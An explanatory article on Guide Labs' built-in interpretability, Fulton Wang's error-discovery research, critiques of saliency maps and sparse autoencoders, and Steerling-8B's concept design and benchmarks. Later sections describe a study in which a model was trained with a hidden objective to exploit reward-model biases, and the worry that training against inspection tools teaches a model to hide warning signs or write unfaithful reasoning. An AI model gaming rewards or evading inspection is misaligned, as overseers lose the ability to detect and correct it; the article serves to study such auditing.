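# Fulton Wang, Guide Labs and the case for built-in interpretability as a basis for AI safety and trust

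## Fulton Wang, Guide Labs and the search for why models err

Guide Labs is a San Francisco company that trains language models whose outputs people can break down into concepts with plain descriptions. Its work belongs to interpretability, the part of machine learning that studies why a model produces the output it does. Much of the company's later argument relies on a claim in its launch text, *Interpretable foundation models* (2024): "You can't debug a system you don't understand." The text gives the example of a developer who calls a model over the internet, gets a wrong answer, and must decide whether to change the prompt, and if so which part, or switch to another model. Guide Labs added the word "reliably" before "debug" when it repeated the claim in its seed funding announcement that November.

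In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Fulton Wang published a method for fixing neural networks that engineers only partly understand. Julius Adebayo, now the chief executive of Guide Labs, contributed equally to the paper. The method looks for the causes of a trained model's errors and doesn't require any change to how the model is trained, so the paper supports one part of the company's case but is rather awkward for another.

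A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z stands for a logit. After "the X-ray shows a broken", the token "hip" might have a logit of 5 and "piano" a logit of −3. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. The model computes the logits in a long calculation that uses parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model Guide Labs has released has eight billion parameters, and none is labelled, so a doctor who looked through them would learn nothing about why "hip" scored highest.

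Post-hoc interpretability studies a model after it has been trained. A researcher might delete words from the prompt and see which deletions lower the logit for "hip". Built-in interpretability trains the model so that specified explanations are part of the calculation that produces the output. A person could then read directly from that calculation that most of the logit for "hip" came from a concept labelled "bone injuries". Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, compares the post-hoc approach to reading tea leaves, arguing that ordinary training leaves a model free to organise its knowledge in any way.

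### Who is on record

Adebayo signs that essay as co-founder and chief executive. MIT News also calls Adebayo a co-founder and lists three MIT degrees, the last a doctorate in 2022. The start-up investor Y Combinator took the company into its Winter 2024 group. Its profile, *Guide Labs*, lists 2023 as the founding year, a team of nine, and Adebayo as the only active founder. Press coverage names Aya Abdelsalam Ismail as a second founder. No known company page or news report gives Wang a role at Guide Labs, and the company's main technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), does not list Wang as an author. Guide Labs counts the 2023 paper among its team's earlier work, but Adebayo's authorship is enough to explain that.

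Initialized Capital led the $9.3 million seed round. In the same post, the company described a language model with about a billion parameters that produces human-understandable factors for its outputs. After that, Guide Labs' *Our Blog* lists only Adebayo's essay, first published a few weeks later, until December 2025, when four technical posts came out within a week. Steerling-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model, followed in February 2026. In June, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chat service that runs on it, to invited users. In 2024, the company had described its customers as people who have to answer for a decision, such as a doctor who wants to know why a model made a diagnosis, or a loan officer checking whether one relied on race or gender.

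### A model that a doctor can read

Wang's early research was squarely on the built-in side, and much of it was for doctors. Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, introduced a classifier that consists of an ordered list of if-then rules, with the estimated risk falling at every step down the list. Their smallest illustration concerns strokes:

- If the patient has a history of heart disease, the risk of a stroke is 7%.
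- Otherwise, if the patient has high blood pressure, the risk is 4%.
- Otherwise, the risk is 1%.

A patient with both conditions stops at the first rule and gets 7%. The list is the whole model, so the explanation always matches the calculation. A physician who only cares about the patients in most danger can read just the top of the list.

The method first collects conditions that occur often enough in the data to be worth a rule. In the experiments, a rule had to cover at least 5% of the patients and could combine no more than two conditions. A search then chooses which rules to keep and their order. The method starts with the odds for patients who match no rule, and each rule further up multiplies the odds of the one below it by at least 1, so the risk never rises on the way down the list.

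Wang and Rudin expected such a severe restriction to reduce accuracy. They measured the loss with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). In predicting which of about 8,000 patients at a US hospital would return within 30 days, the rule list scored 0.80. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.82, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.79. The lists had six or seven rules, though the data had more than thirty features. In the list fitted to all the patients, those with bed sores and missed appointments had the highest risk, 33%. On four public datasets, the rule list scored 0.03 to 0.06 below the best method.

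This work is part of *Addressing two issues in machine learning*, the doctoral thesis that Rudin supervised at MIT. Wang (2018) concluded there that a model can gain interpretability without losing much accuracy on real data. The conclusion holds for tables with a few dozen columns. Nobody can write out a language model as seven rules, and results on hospital readmissions are poor evidence of how much accuracy a readable model of text would lose.

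Wang (2018) wrote in *Thesis Summary* that people are more likely to trust and use a model they understand, a reason for building such models that has little to do with debugging. In one project described there, Wang and other researchers modeled how patients' sexual function recovers after prostate surgery, and constrained the predictions to fit what urologists already expected in order to gain their trust. This gives urologists a reason to use the model, but it is not evidence that the predictions are accurate.

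The plans at the end of the summary include both models that explain their own decisions and post-hoc explanations of black-box models, so Wang did not treat readable models as the only approach.

### Sorting mistakes by their cause

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) belongs to the post-hoc part of that plan. Wang was then at Meta and Adebayo at Prescient Design, part of the drug company Genentech. The paper starts with a hypothetical case in which a model is trained to detect hip fractures on one hospital's X-rays and then used at another. The first hospital's scanner leaves a frequency pattern in its images, and the model learns to rely on it. The pattern is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Some of the model's mistakes at the second hospital come from this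 pattern, and others come from a mismatch between the two hospitals' patients. Anyone reviewing the mistakes sees both kinds mixed together, with no labels to show which X-rays contain the scanner pattern.

The task is to sort the test examples into groups, called slices, so that some slices have low accuracy and the mistakes within a slice share a cause. Earlier methods mostly grouped examples that a neural network represented similarly. Wang and colleagues defined two predictions as having the same cause if the same training examples pushed the model towards them.

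To measure the push they used the influence function. It estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if someone removed one training example and trained the model again. (The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability.) Retraining once for every training example is out of the question, so a formula stands in for it:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

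Here z′ is the training example and z the test example. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the rate at which the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing the curvature of the average loss, or roughly how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Applying H⁻¹ to ∇L(z′) gives, up to a constant, how the parameters would shift if z′ were removed. Multiplying by ∇L(z) converts that shift into a change in the test loss. A positive result means the training example was helping, since the loss would rise without it, and a negative result means it was doing harm.

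Each test example now has a list of influences, one for every training example, and Wang and colleagues took this list as the explanation of the prediction. Such lists are too long to group conveniently. H is much worse: for the 8.9 million parameters in one of their experiments it would have about 79 trillion entries. So they approximated the inverse as M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where M usually had only 100 columns and λ is a small diagonal matrix, and gave each example a vector of 100 numbers, its influence embedding:

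μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The dot product of two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) approximates the influence of one example on the other. A short proof shows that test examples with close embeddings also have close influence lists. The only remaining step is K-means, a standard procedure that sorts points into K groups around K centres. Since a user may not know what K should be, a second version keeps splitting groups until it finds slices that meet set limits on size and accuracy, such as at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy.

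It helps to see what puts two examples together. If one considers only the last layer of the network, their similarity comes down to

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′

where y is the correct answer, p the predicted probabilities and x the network's internal representation of the input. The first factor is large when the model is wrong about both examples in the same direction, the second when it represents them alike.

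For any bad slice, the method also lists the "opponents", the training examples whose total influence on the slice is most harmful. A person then examines them to try to work out what went wrong.

### How well it worked

The main test, DCBench, supplies 1,235 models with known faults. Its makers created the faults by removing some examples of a class from the training data, introducing a spurious correlation or mislabeling some examples. Because the test examples affected by each fault were known, Wang and colleagues could count how many of the top ten examples in a discovered slice were among them. They compared their method with Domino, previously the best on this benchmark, which groups examples using features from CLIP, a separately trained model of images and text.

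| Share of the top ten in the faulty group | Rare class | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65, Domino 0.40 | 0.55, Domino 0.45 | 0.67, Domino 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57, Domino 0.39 | 0.62, Domino 0.60 | 0.73, Domino 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64, Domino 0.60 | 0.65, Domino 0.55 | 0.81, Domino 0.90 |

The new method led in eight of the nine comparisons, though its lead was only 0.02 for spurious correlations in medical images, the case closest to the hip fractures. Wang and colleagues also found its slices more coherent than Domino's in the 1,219 settings where it won. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the clustering itself minimises the quantity used to measure coherence.

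SpotCheck, the second benchmark, uses artificial images in which a model has to detect a square, and the experimenters control which features cause it to make errors. The method found 91% of these blindspots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the strongest rival, but its false discovery rate was 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. Wang and colleagues consider this an improvement, though an auditor who has to investigate every reported blindspot might disagree.

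In a case study on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method found 25 bad slices in the predictions of a standard image classifier. One slice grouped misclassified pictures of vine snakes and analogue clocks. This odd pairing makes sense because the slice's opponents all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

A model that classified news articles into four topics made 475 errors on its test set, and nine slices contained about 440 of them. This concentration is partly to be expected, because four topics allow only twelve kinds of error and the method uses the test set's labels to form the slices. Still, one interesting slice contained 139 articles, nearly all labelled science and technology, which the model almost always classified as business. They included reports on Intel's profits, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels were wrong.

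The last study most closely resembles the scanner example. The researchers added a mark (a tag, a stripe or a blur) to every training X-ray from one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test images unmarked. For each of the three marks, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty test images, and around 80% of its opponents were training images with the mark. Because every mid-puberty training image had the mark, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the mark or the class was responsible. But we would expect training images of a class to help a model with that class, so opponents from the same class are a good reason to investigate.

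### What the method needs, and what it leaves to people

The method works on ordinary networks that have already been trained and doesn't require a model designed for inspection. It supports the aim of debugging but not the claim that interpretability must be built in. The 2024 slogan is wrong if taken literally, because the news classifier was opaque and its errors still fell into groups that a person could act on.

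Guide Labs has more of a case with "reliably" in the sentence. Wang and colleagues name two limitations. The test data must already contain the kind of error being sought, so a hospital that tested its fracture model only on images from its own scanner would find nothing wrong. The method also returns a set of harmful training examples without naming the feature they share, so a person has to notice it, as with the clock hand. A model with labelled concepts might shorten that step if one of its concepts corresponds to the fault and has an accurate label. The developer in the launch text could not use the method, because it requires the model's parameters and training data, and a customer calling a commercial model over the internet usually has neither.

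Size is another obstacle. The 2023 experiments used image, time-series and text classifiers, and for the ImageNet network the researchers took gradients from 8.9 million parameters. Steerling-8B has about 900 times as many parameters, and Guide Labs says its training data contains 11 billion passages. Computing the influence of each passage would require a separate gradient. The tracing tool that the company showed in March 2026 needs less computation because it ranks training passages by how close they are in meaning to what the model wrote. A close match shows that the training data contained something similar, but not whether the model would have written anything different without that passage, which is what an influence function tries to estimate.

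## Why Guide Labs distrusts explanations made after training

Developers first train an ordinary language model only to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This loss doesn't depend on how the model organizes concepts, so two models that predict equally well get the same loss even if one stores everything it has learned about bone injuries in one place and the other scatters it over thousands of numbers. Adebayo gives the example of a model that other researchers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Its directions were almost perfect, but its internal map of the city had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads. A tool that assumed the model contained an accurate map would be looking for something that training never produced.

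*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies this objection to post-hoc tools in general. Guide Labs accepts that such a tool can correctly explain a particular model, but argues that its user has no guarantee of this, because each tool assumes some structure that standard training does nothing to create.

### What probes, written reasoning and word scores leave open

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. Suppose a probe can tell from the hidden states whether a medical note describes a smoker. The model may still ignore that information when it predicts the diagnosis. Researchers have also trained accurate probes on randomised representations, so a high score is weak evidence that the model learned anything about smoking. To find out whether the model uses the information,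 researchers have to change it and watch the output. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* adds that changing two directions in the hidden states at once can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Training can reward a correct answer at the end of a fluent argument without checking that the argument led to the answer. A model might recognise an exam question from its training data, for example, and still write a plausible derivation. I think the criticism needs a qualification here

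The model takes its own written steps as input when it produces the answer, so they do affect the output. But there is no guarantee that they affect it in the way a reader would suppose.

Input attribution gives each word of the prompt a score. One family of methods uses the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes when the word's numerical representation changes very slightly. Users generally want to know what would happen if the word were removed, which is a much bigger change. Suppose the logit for "fracture" rises steeply as "fell" is gradually introduced, then levels off. The gradient is close to zero once the logit has levelled off, although removing the word might lower the logit by 3.

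One could instead remove the word and measure the drop directly. But something has to replace the word, and the usual replacements, such as zeros or a random token, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. We learn little about the word from the model's output on such an input. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B by masking words and having the model restore them, so a masked word is a normal input for this model.

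### Explanations of a broken network

Adebayo's doubts about attribution predate the company. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until none remained. After each step, they compared the new highlights with the originals. If a method depends on what the model learned, its highlights should change a lot.

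In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model on them. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A method that highlights the same parts of an image for this model as for a properly trained one can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their highlights hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Those highlights looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any learning. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, gave a mixed result. A person could still make out the bird in its highlights after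 several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers changed.

Adebayo's essay is less careful than the 2018 paper, which warned against judging these methods by eye. The essay shows the output of fifteen methods on a network with a random last layer, and Adebayo concludes that methods whose output still looks plausible are not explaining the model. By the 2018 paper's numerical measures, some of these methods did respond to the randomization. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. Passing the test rules out a method that ignores the model, but a method can respond to the weights and still give the wrong explanation.

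### Sparse autoencoders and their random rivals

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. It approximates each hidden state x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

There are far more directions than entries in x, but training keeps nearly all the weights z at zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction d then stands for one idea. They label a direction by looking at the texts on which it is active, which is how they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Guide Labs objects that learning to reconstruct the hidden states doesn't make the SAE's directions the units that the model computes with. SAEs trained from different random starting points also find different sets of directions.

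The company's main evidence is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. About 20 were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well without finding most of the directions used to make it.

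Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and gave each SAE 73,728 directions. In one version the directions were random and only the rule for when each becomes active could learn. In another, the directions could move a little from their random starting points. A third version fixed the activity patterns at random and learned the directions. These are the results for one common type of SAE:

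| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random activity patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one direction, and guessing would score 0.50. One example of the editing test is making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each direction and then predict from the description which texts would activate that direction. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% of the time for the version whose directions stayed close to their random starting values.

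No single random SAE matches the trained one on every test, so Adebayo's summary that random SAEs match trained ones is too strong. The random version that comes closest at detection does badly at editing. Across several layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The most successful random version is also not fully random, because each of its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, a turn of that size can bring a direction much closer to something meaningful. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the turning can't fully explain that version's success.

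Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. This seems right, because a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but that doesn't mean the SAE has found nothing.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Guide Labs sets out what training would have to guarantee instead. The paper calls a model inherently interpretable, for a specified kind of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

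- Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much a logit will change if someone intervenes, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered, such as a masked word or a concept at a strength that occurs in practice.
- Interpretation: the description that people read is an accurate account of what the quantity encodes.
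- Coverage: the named quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation shows the remainder openly.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between the main network and the output. The module represents the hidden state as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a residual. The output layer then computes each token's logit as a dot product with this sum. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits exactly:

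logit = sum of concept contributions + residual

In a made-up example, the model is completing "After the match, the captain said that", and the logit for "he" is 5.0. The concept "sports" contributes 2.4, "leadership" 1.3 and "news reporting" 0.6, and the residual is 0.7. Because the last step is a plain sum, setting "sports" to zero lowers the logit to 2.6, and removing "leadership" as well lowers it to 1.3. The three concepts account for 86% of the original logit.

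The exactness applies to logits, not probabilities. If removing "sports" also lowers the logit for "she" by 2.4, the odds between the two words stay the same. The sum also starts late in the calculation. It can show that "sports" raised the logit for "he", but the many layers below the concept module determine whether "sports" is active, and those remain as opaque as in any other model. Guide Labs says explicitly that its definition covers specified explanations and doesn't guarantee that people can understand every part of the network.

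Two equally accurate models can support contradictory explanations of the same output, and the paper also offers the design as an answer to this problem. Guide Labs gives every model the same list of concepts and the same formula. This makes the explanations comparable, but a second training run could still assign 1.1 to "sports" where the first assigned 2.4.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose the "sports" concept also carries information about gender, an example of concept leakage from the paper. Perhaps most of the sports articles in the training data were about men. Gender might then account for 0.9 of the 2.4 that the concept adds to "he". Setting the concept to zero still lowers the logit to 2.6, so agreement holds perfectly. But someone checking whether the model relied on gender would see "sports", "leadership" and "news reporting" and wrongly conclude that it hadn't.

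Training encourages this to some extent. The model has to predict the next token and also match the concept labels in the training data, and extra information about gender helps with the first task without necessarily hurting the second. Guide Labs adds terms to the loss to keep concepts close to their labels and independent of one another. These terms should reduce leakage, but they don't provide a guarantee as the arithmetic does.

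This example helps address an objection raised soon after the release. *Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post called this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model will learn to pass the inspection without otherwise changing its behavior.

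The same objection came up on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where the user adebayoj had posted the release and was answering questions for the company. The company replied that the output layer works directly on the concepts, so anyone can calculate any concept's effect on any logit. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, because a concept with a contribution of 2.4 does have a causal effect, whatever its label. But it doesn't answer the objection that the label can be misleading even when the effect is real, as with "sports" and gender.

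The nickname doesn't fit very well either. The danger is greatest when developers penalise a model because a tool has detected something bad, since any change that stops the tool from detecting it then lowers the loss. Guide Labs rewards the model for recognising what a text is about, and hiding a concept would usually make the loss worse. However, the labels describe passages of text, so the model learns a concept called "deception" from passages about deception. The labels can't establish whether that concept also becomes active when the model is deceiving someone.

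The reply on Hacker News also claimed that training the concepts with the model avoids the problems of SAEs, including the different results from different starting points. This is plausible for the roughly 33,000 known concepts, because the labels fix what each one should mean. Steerling-8B also has about 100,000 discovered concepts without labels, which the reply itself compared to a type of SAE. Those concepts are on the path to the output, but people still have to work out what each one means after training, and a second training run could produce a different set.

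### Audits of models that nobody designed to be read

On Hacker News, adebayoj extended the company's slogan about debugging, writing that people can't align, audit or fix a system they don't understand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, is a good counterexample for auditing. The researchers gave a language model a secret aim. They used invented documents to teach it about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others.

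Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches through the data and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team that didn't find it could only query the model.

The result shows that an audit can succeed without the guarantees Guide Labs asks for, though not how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams combined several methods. An auditor can treat an SAE direction as a lead and check it against the training data or the model's behaviour, so an unreliable label wastes some time but needn't make the conclusion wrong. The lack of a guarantee matters much more when an audit finds nothing. Anthropic's researchers knew there was a problem to find because they had put it there, but with an ordinary model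 nobody can tell whether the audit missed a problem or there was none.

Anyone who wants to look inside a frontier model currently has little choice but to use post-hoc methods, because Guide Labs has released nothing larger than Steerling-8B.

The two approaches have begun to overlap. Goodfire, another San Francisco interpretability company, started with post-hoc tools and now also uses their findings to guide training. This supports Adebayo's view that reliable tools require some control over how a model learns. It also brings Goodfire closer to the danger the LessWrong post described, because training a model not to show a warning sign may remove the sign but leave the underlying problem in place.

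## What built-in interpretability costs and whether it scales

To train concepts into a model, Guide Labs needed text with concept labels, but nobody had labelled enough of it, so the company built Atlas, a system that labels text automatically. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how a language model from the French company Mistral assigned a set of tags to each of 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. Software then grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and the Mistral model rated how coherent each group was. Guide Labs dropped the low-rated groups, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 known concepts.

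Guide Labs then trained a much smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. The labelling seems to have taken relatively little compute. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the labelling model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would have needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, around 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

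The quality of the labels is a bigger concern. The Mistral model scored their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. Concepts derived from its own tags averaged 3.50, while the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. People checked 50 passages from each of the two earlier steps and gave scores about 0.4 higher than the Mistral model did.

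### How Steerling-8B is made

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens, and it generates text the same way. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills in the position where its prediction has the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is complete before starting the next one. Within a block, it can use words on both sides of a gap. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often takes several words to express.

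The concept module then splits each hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a known part, a discovered part and the residual. There are 101,196 discovered concepts, and every concept has a strength between 0 and 1. At each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The finished model's output layer receives the same numbers it would without the module. An ability that no concept captures can still reach the output through the residual, which helps explain why the module reduces performance so little. To make the model rely less on this route, Guide Labs randomly switched off part of the residual during training.

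Four losses shape the model:

- The language-modelling loss rewards it for restoring the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares its known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. If "sports" has a strength of 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
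- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlations between the known part and the discovered part. It treats each part as a whole, so it doesn't stop two known concepts from overlapping.

To limit concept leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's estimates of the known concepts with the Atlas labels every time at first, about half the time later, and never by the end. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing the labels out completely during the main training run left the model just as capable. But the score for how well its concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when Guide Labs kept using the labels half the time. So a model can lose much of its interpretability without doing worse on capability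 tests.

### A fixed cost is still a cost

Guide Labs measured how built-in interpretability affects loss by training four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. For each of four compute budgets, it varied model size and the amount of training text to find the combination with the lowest loss. It then fitted curves showing how the best loss falls as compute grows.

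The compute budgets listed in the paper span a factor of about 17 for models without the module (6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations) and about 31 for models with it (10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰). Both ranges are smaller than the three orders of magnitude that the company says this test covers.

Guide Labs says the module adds a "small, fixed" offset, but the paper reports this offset as a change in the exponents of the loss curves and gives no single figure for the gap in loss. With loss modeled as proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is compute, the exponent a rose from 0.060 to 0.070 in the left-to-right models and from 0.053 to 0.072 in the diffusion models. A higher exponent means that loss falls faster as compute increases. Read literally, these numbers imply that models with concepts start with higher loss than the others but eventually reach lower loss.

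Guide Labs doesn't draw that conclusion, and gives a good reason. Even the smallest models must include the whole concept library, which makes up 89% of the parameters at the smallest size but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the small models unusually bad and the curve too steep. The results are decent evidence that the gap doesn't grow within the tested range, but they don't show how large it would be in a much bigger model.

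Even a constant gap in loss takes extra compute to close. Suppose the module always raised the loss by 0.05, and loss fell as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.06. At a loss of 2.5, a developer would need about 39% more compute to offset the module's effect. At a loss of 2.0, the developer would need about 51% more, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute.

Guide Labs has been inconsistent about whether interpretability reduces performance. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) call interpretability a "fixed tax", but in the same paragraph they announce scaling "without sacrificing performance". Only the first description fits their results, which show a modest penalty at equal compute.

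Guide Labs also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The fitted curve predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, a miss of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Steerling-8B therefore assigned roughly 10% less probability to the correct token than predicted. The forecast was respectable, since Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiments, and a simpler curve missed by 0.47. But it tests whether developers can predict the loss of a model with concepts, not how much the concepts raise that loss. Measuring that at this size would require an 8B model trained on the same text without the module, which the paper doesn't include.

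### Against other open models

Guide Labs compared the base version of Steerling-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with six open models of similar size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Released | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | February 2026 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
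| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | November 2023 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | February 2024 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| LLaDA 8B | February 2025 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers' average, although they used 2 to 16 times more compute. That figure is right, but the average includes two models from 2023, which Steerling-8B beats, and four later ones, which lead it by 8 to 16 points. Most of the peer scores come from their developers' own reports, so the tests may not have been run in the same way. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of tests, about a quarter below the average of five peers.

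It would be unfair to attribute all of this to the concept module, because Steerling-8B had less compute and its main training run included little maths or code. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is probably the closest comparison, but its training data and compute still differ from Steerling-8B's.

None of these models is near the frontier. The strongest systems of late 2026 can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The base version of Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the short exercises in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

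### How much the concepts explain

The release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token's logit comes from concepts. The later paper gives 88%, or 89% after instruction training. These percentages combine known and discovered concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts whose meaning was fixed in advance.

The calculation also ignores signs. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtract 2, and the residual adds 1. By this calculation, concepts account for 5 of the 6 units, or 83%. But the final logit is 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

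Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is encouraging, but the model still had its discovered concepts and had been trained to cope with losing part of its residual. When the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no residual, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings where guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs kept a residual in Steerling-8B because of this loss of capability, although the model described in December 2025 had none.

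Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that the company names each discovered concept by looking at the tokens that concept promotes most. The company found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. Most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp.

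To save memory, Guide Labs built the directions for all 101,196 discovered concepts from only 256 underlying ones. At most 256 of the concept directions can therefore be linearly independent, which makes a great deal of overlap unavoidable, although the company argues that its design avoids the overlapping directions found in ordinary models.

People judged only a small part of all this:

| Measure | Result | Judge |
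|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the labels used in training | 2.94 out of 5 | Mistral model |
| Detection of known concepts | 96.2% AUC | Comparison with automatic labels |
| Match between a known concept's name and the tokens it promotes | 3.77 out of 5 | Mistral model |
| Crispness of discovered concepts | Mostly 7–8 out of 10 | A language model |
| Fit between a concept's name and its characteristic words | 3.98 out of 5 | Eight people |

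AUC is the same ranking measure as the AUROC used for the hospital data. Most concepts are rare, so even with an AUC of 96.2%, many passages without a concept can rank above those that have it. If this AUC applied to a topic found in 250 out of a million passages, a passage on that topic would rank, on average, below about 38,000 passages that lacked it.

In the first part of the human study, nine people tried to name 100 concepts, using words that occur unusually often in passages labelled with each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In the second part, people rated possible names without knowing where they came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts 2.72 or less.

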